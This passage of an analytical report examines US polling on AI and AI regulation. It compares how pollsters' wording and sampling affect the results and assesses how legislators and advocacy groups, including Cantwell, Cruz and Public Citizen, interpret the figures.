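As evidence that its panels are sound, the AI Policy Institute says it paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is some evidence against careless fieldwork, but it cannot reveal a bias that both samples share, because YouGov's respondents also sign up to take polls for pay. YouGov regularly runs polls for clients, including The Economist, CBS News and campaign groups, so its name on a poll does not show who chose the questions.

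The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 is an older example of how a sponsor's wording can affect poll results. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. The AI Policy Institute reported that most Californian voters supported it, after asking about safety tests and liability for catastrophes. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reported more opposition than support, after telling people about state bureaucrats, heavy fines for startups and companies leaving California. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so they knew little about it beyond the pollster's description.

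### Young adults and opt-in panels

Pollsters disagree about whether young people are more worried about AI than older people, and their findings differ by type of sample. Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC and Annenberg, which use probability panels, all find more negative views among the young. In Gallup's 2026 survey, for instance, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The opt-in polls suggest the opposite. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over, and YouGov found adults under 45 more hopeful than older people about AI's effect on their own lives.

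These questions differ, but YouGov and Annenberg both asked about building data centres near people's homes, within about seven weeks of each other in mid-2026.

| Group | YouGov: support | YouGov: oppose | Annenberg: support | Annenberg: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 24% | 60% | 14% | 61% |
| Under 30 | 32% | 50% | 8% | 70% |

The YouGov and Annenberg polls found nearly identical opposition among adults as a whole, but support among those under 30 was 32% in YouGov's poll and 8% in Annenberg's. Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, which probably lowered support at every age, but that would not explain why people under 30 were the most supportive age group in YouGov's poll and the most opposed in Annenberg's. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, which gives its 8% a margin of error of roughly five points, far less than the 24-point gap.

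The type of sample is a likely cause, since Pew found opt-in samples especially inaccurate for adults under 30 when it compared survey methods. The probability panels deserve more weight for claims about how young Americans see AI.

### Where the pollsters agree

Support for checking powerful AI systems before release is high under every wording. It ranges from 59% in the AI Policy Institute's question, which gave arguments on both sides, to 89% in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which reports a July 2026 poll on independent review of the most powerful systems. In Gallup's survey with SCSP, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48% wanted the government to run them. A legislator can rely on majority support for testing, but not on a particular level of support, and the public seems to care who does the testing.

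The pollsters also find similar expectations about jobs. In 2026, 79% told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, and 71% told Pew the same about twenty years. Both figures had risen since 2024, from 75% and 64%. Much of the gap between the two pollsters could be because Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose.

Poll results on whether AI could wipe out humanity depend far more on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov adapted a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches AI, and asked people whether they agreed that creating an artificial superintelligence would kill all of humanity, no matter who created it. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Many people evidently worry about a catastrophe they do not regard as certain,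 so the 73% is a poor guide to how many expect it to happen.

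## What do legislators and campaigners say the figures prove, and does it follow?

Polls measure how people feel about AI, so legislators and campaigners who quote them need a further argument about what the government should do. Some argue that public concern about AI is a demand for regulation. Others dismiss the concern as vague, treat it as an obstacle to adopting the technology, or argue that people who distrust the government don't want it in charge of AI.

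### A privacy figure at a hearing on AI

On 11 July 2024, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state and chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Pew in her opening remarks at a committee hearing on privacy and AI. In the text the committee released, *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI’s Acceleration*, she said that "the majority of Americans across the political spectrum support regulation". In the committee's official record, *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), she said the majority "want more support for regulation". She did not specify the kind of regulation in either version.

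Her previous sentence was "Privacy is not a partisan issue", and her next was about companies buying and selling personal data, so she was probably referring to the 2023 survey in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy*. In that survey, 72% wanted more government regulation of what companies can do with customers' personal information (78% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans), 18% wanted about the same amount and 7% wanted less. Pew's 58% figure on AI regulation cannot be her source, because Pew ran the survey behind it a month after the hearing.

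Cantwell was arguing for a privacy bill, so the 2023 result suited her purpose. It had an advantage over Pew's later AI question because Pew had asked people directly whether they wanted more regulation, not which failure they feared. But the hearing had AI in its title, so anyone who quotes her sentence alone will probably take it as a finding about AI.

The 72% figure does not show which privacy law Congress should pass. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, spoke next and also called for a national privacy standard, but he opposed Cantwell's bill because he thought it would give too much power to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Someone among the 72% could agree with either senator. In the same survey, 72% also said they understood little or nothing about existing privacy laws. At least 44% of adults (72 + 72 − 100) therefore wanted more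 regulation and said they knew little about the current rules, and few of them could have had a firm view on the FTC's powers.

### Two campaign groups

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that lobbies for stricter AI laws, cites Pew's AI polling in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo to lawmakers that collects results from more than 20 polls. The memo reports Pew's finding that about six in ten adults, including 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, worried more about too little AI regulation than too much. It also cites a later Pew survey in which 57% rated AI's risks for society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high.

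The memo includes Pew's finding that 59% had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly. It leaves out that slightly more people, 62%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

Public Citizen also goes well beyond Pew's evidence when it claims in its memo that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI’s development and deployment". Many people who want firmer rules use the technology. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, and 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it.

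In May 2023 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, publicised a survey by the polling firm Change Research rather than Pew. It did so on the day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about AI regulation. The press release, *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI*, did not say who had paid for the survey.

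The two-to-one margin was 41% for Congress and 20% for technology companies, so about 39% chose neither. The survey also found that 54% wanted Congress to act swiftly to regulate AI "in a way that promotes privacy, fairness, and safety". If respondents saw that wording, they were judging a law described only by its benefits. But the survey asked about action by Congress, so it was closer to the subject of the hearing than Pew's questions would have been. The Tech Oversight Project acknowledged that a third of Americans were still making up their minds.

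### Concern as a mandate

Public Citizen has a good case that the public leans towards regulation. In Pew's survey, people who worried about too little regulation outnumbered those who worried about too much by nearly three to one, and were a majority in both parties. The AI experts Pew surveyed gave almost the same answer, and other pollsters find majority support for safety testing. These results make it hard for a legislator who opposes every AI rule to claim that voters agree.

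But "not far enough" is a much weaker claim than the "crackdown" in the memo's title, and Pew did not ask which rules people wanted. The memo's evidence for the strongest measures comes from other sources, mostly organisations that campaign for them. The Future of Life Institute supplied the figure on an immediate pause, and the AI Policy Institute the one on making companies get government approval before release.

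Privacy law also shows that broad public support may not produce legislation. Pew found strong support in both parties for more regulation of personal data in 2019 and again in 2023. Yet in September 2025 Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, was still asking Congress for a comprehensive federal privacy law (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Legislators had agreed on the general aim but not on a bill, and voters had not forced them to settle on one.

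### How much do voters care?

Some critics of AI regulation think fear is a bad basis for policy, however many people share it. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, put this view to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024. He warned against "a rush to over-regulate based on hypothetical worst case thinking" and said that if "fear-based policies" held back American AI, China would win (transcript in Miller, 2024, *Joint Hearing on “Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth”*). He asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. R Street was still calling for one a year later.

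Thierer's argument applies to opinion polls, although he did not mention them in his opening statement. If people fear harms that may never happen, and know little about the technology or the law, a legislator has reason to give their fears less weight. Pew's results lend this some support, since one in five people could not say whether they feared too much AI regulation or too little.

AI also has low salience, meaning few people rank it among their most important issues. In a June 2026 survey of voters published by Puck (2026), 1% chose AI from a list of 16 issues as the biggest facing the country and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and economic issues led by a wide margin.

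Senior congressional staff had the same impression. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports a spring survey that asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. The survey measures what staff believed about voters, but it helps explain why a member of Congress might feel free to ignore a 58% majority.

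GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* argues the opposite, that AI was becoming a "kitchen-table issue" through its effects on prices, jobs and political power. That is plausible, and polls that make people choose from a list would miss it. Someone who expects AI to take her job, or blames data centres for her electricity bill, would probably choose "jobs and the economy" or "cost of living" in Puck's survey. It is unknown how many voters think this way, so the 4% could understate AI's importance by a little or a lot.

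Low salience is also a weak reason to disregard what people want. Education and abortion were each a first or second choice for 2% of respondents in Puck's survey, half of AI's share, yet few politicians would conclude that public opinion on schools or abortion doesn't matter. The ranking helps legislators estimate how many votes they might lose over a decision on AI, but it doesn't show whether the decision is right.

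Congress can also act decisively on an issue that few voters rank first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025) attributes the result to an "uproar" from state advocates, which suggests that organised groups had more influence than voters at large.

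Most of the experts Pew surveyed, who know far more about AI than most people, shared the worry about too little regulation, which is a further problem for the charge that the public is uninformed. Public ignorance doesn't favour a moratorium either, because a moratorium is also a policy choice. Even firm critics of regulation accept some rules. At the July 2024 hearing, Cruz blamed "hysterical doomsday prophecies" for the Biden administration's AI proposals, but he also promoted his own bill, the Take It Down Act, which targets fake explicit images of real people and has since become law.

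### Concern as a barrier to adoption

Two researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have told Congress that public unease could slow the spread of AI. Both spoke for themselves, and they proposed different remedies.

Mark Muro (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in March that "significant pessimism" had begun to "complicate the moment". He cited no poll, but listed fears about automation, future skills and the effects of data centres on local communities. He proposed giving more people a stake in AI through research funding, regional technology clusters, training, infrastructure and security for workers. He noted that the federal government had spent $3.32 billion on AI research in 2025, about a tenth of the $32 billion in yearly non-defence spending that a national commission had recommended reaching by 2026. He also cited an estimate that generative AI could disrupt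 at least half the tasks of 30% of workers, and wanted Congress to consider retraining, wage insurance and temporary income support for people who lose their jobs.

Six months earlier, Turner Lee (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, had started from the Trump administration's AI plan, which names distrust as one obstacle to adoption. "Trust in AI systems and large-scale AI adoption require robust consumer protection frameworks," she wrote. She asked for laws on privacy and consumer protection, human oversight of automated decisions, and enough money for the agencies that enforce the rules. One of her examples was a child welfare screening tool that disproportionately flagged Black families for neglect investigations. Social workers disagreed with its risk ratings a third of the time. Like Muro, Turner Lee also wanted more research funding and training, but Muro's five priorities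 do not include consumer protection.

Pew's figures suggest that people have both kinds of worry. Most expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which Muro's proposals address. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, against 3% who expected it to be more secure, and neither retraining nor research grants would do much about that. A majority also wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives (Pew Research Center, 2025). These results support including consumer protection, although Pew did not test whether either remedy would make people less concerned.

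Even some opponents of state AI laws expect legislation to build trust. At the hearing where Turner Lee testified, Fabrizio called for a ten-year pause in enforcing state and local AI laws, but also said that a federal privacy law would "give Americans confidence in these life-changing technologies".

Jonathan Liebert, who runs the Better Business Bureau of Southern Colorado, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that fear often decreases when people receive practical training. Rev's transcript, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*, records that he had trained more than 5,500 people since 2025. Many presumably came because they already wanted to use AI, so their reactions may not be typical.

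All of these witnesses assume that concern holds back adoption, but Pew's trends show little sign of that for chatbots. The share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while the "more concerned" share was 52% in both years. Pew reworded its question about use in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The differences between age groups show little sign of it either. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to expect AI to harm society (48% against 37%).

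People evidently adopt technology that worries them, perhaps because employers expect it or because they benefit immediately. Use might have grown even faster if fewer people were concerned. It is also easier to try a chatbot and stop using it than to walk away from an AI's medical diagnosis or loan decision. If concern slows adoption, it probably does so most where mistakes do serious harm, and Turner Lee's safeguards are meant for those uses.

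### Does distrust of government count against regulation?

By February 2026, two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. An opponent of regulation could argue against giving new powers to an institution that most people expect to misuse or waste them. Cruz made the underlying argument in 2024, without citing Pew, when he objected to rules written by "all-knowing bureaucrats" and to the power Cantwell's bill would give "unelected commissioners".

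The Next Web read the same Pew result in nearly the opposite way, suggesting that Washington's failure to produce a coherent set of AI rules had "registered with the public". On that reading, people lack confidence because the government has done too little. Pew's results by party raise problems for both interpretations. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
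|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. The share of people lacking confidence in the government fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. If the two groups are about the same size, the changes average to a rise of five or six points, close to the overall increase from 62% to 67%. So growing distrust among Democrats accounts for the whole increase. The lack of federal rules cannot easily explain why Republicans became more confident.

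Democrats did not appear to turn against AI rules after Trump took office, as they should have if distrust of the government meant opposition to regulation. In Gallup's 2025 survey, they were more likely than Republicans to put AI safety rules ahead of speed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in March 2025 only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union. About a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Because the EU has a comprehensive AI law, Democrats' doubts about the United States probably don't reflect a dislike of regulation.

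Many people want rules and doubt that the government will write good ones. In August 2024, 58% of adults worried more about too little regulation, and 62% lacked confidence in the government. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults must have held both views. Among Republicans, the minimum was 25%.

Who holds office explains only part of this distrust. Most Republicans lacked confidence in the government even with a Republican president, and so did most Democrats under Biden. Opponents of regulation can fairly say that majorities in both parties doubt the government's competence whoever is president. But 59% also had little or no confidence in companies, so anyone who cites distrust as a reason to keep the government out has to explain why distrust of companies isn't a reason against leaving AI to the industry. Confidence in companies has also become more partisan. The gap between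 the parties grew from almost nothing in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, perhaps partly because Democrats associate AI companies with the Trump administration.

Concern about AI has tracked which party holds the presidency less closely than confidence in government has. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president, and reached 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. The overall figure barely moved in those two years because the changes in the two parties nearly cancelled out. A change of president might explain the Republican decline, but most of the Democratic rise happened before that change.

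Distrust of Washington could also lead people to prefer state laws to federal ones, but polls conflict on this. Public Citizen cites a survey for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which voters trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. But in Annenberg's 2026 survey, people who wanted the federal government to take the lead outnumbered those who preferred the states by a similar margin. Some people may trust their state more but still want one set of rules for the whole country.
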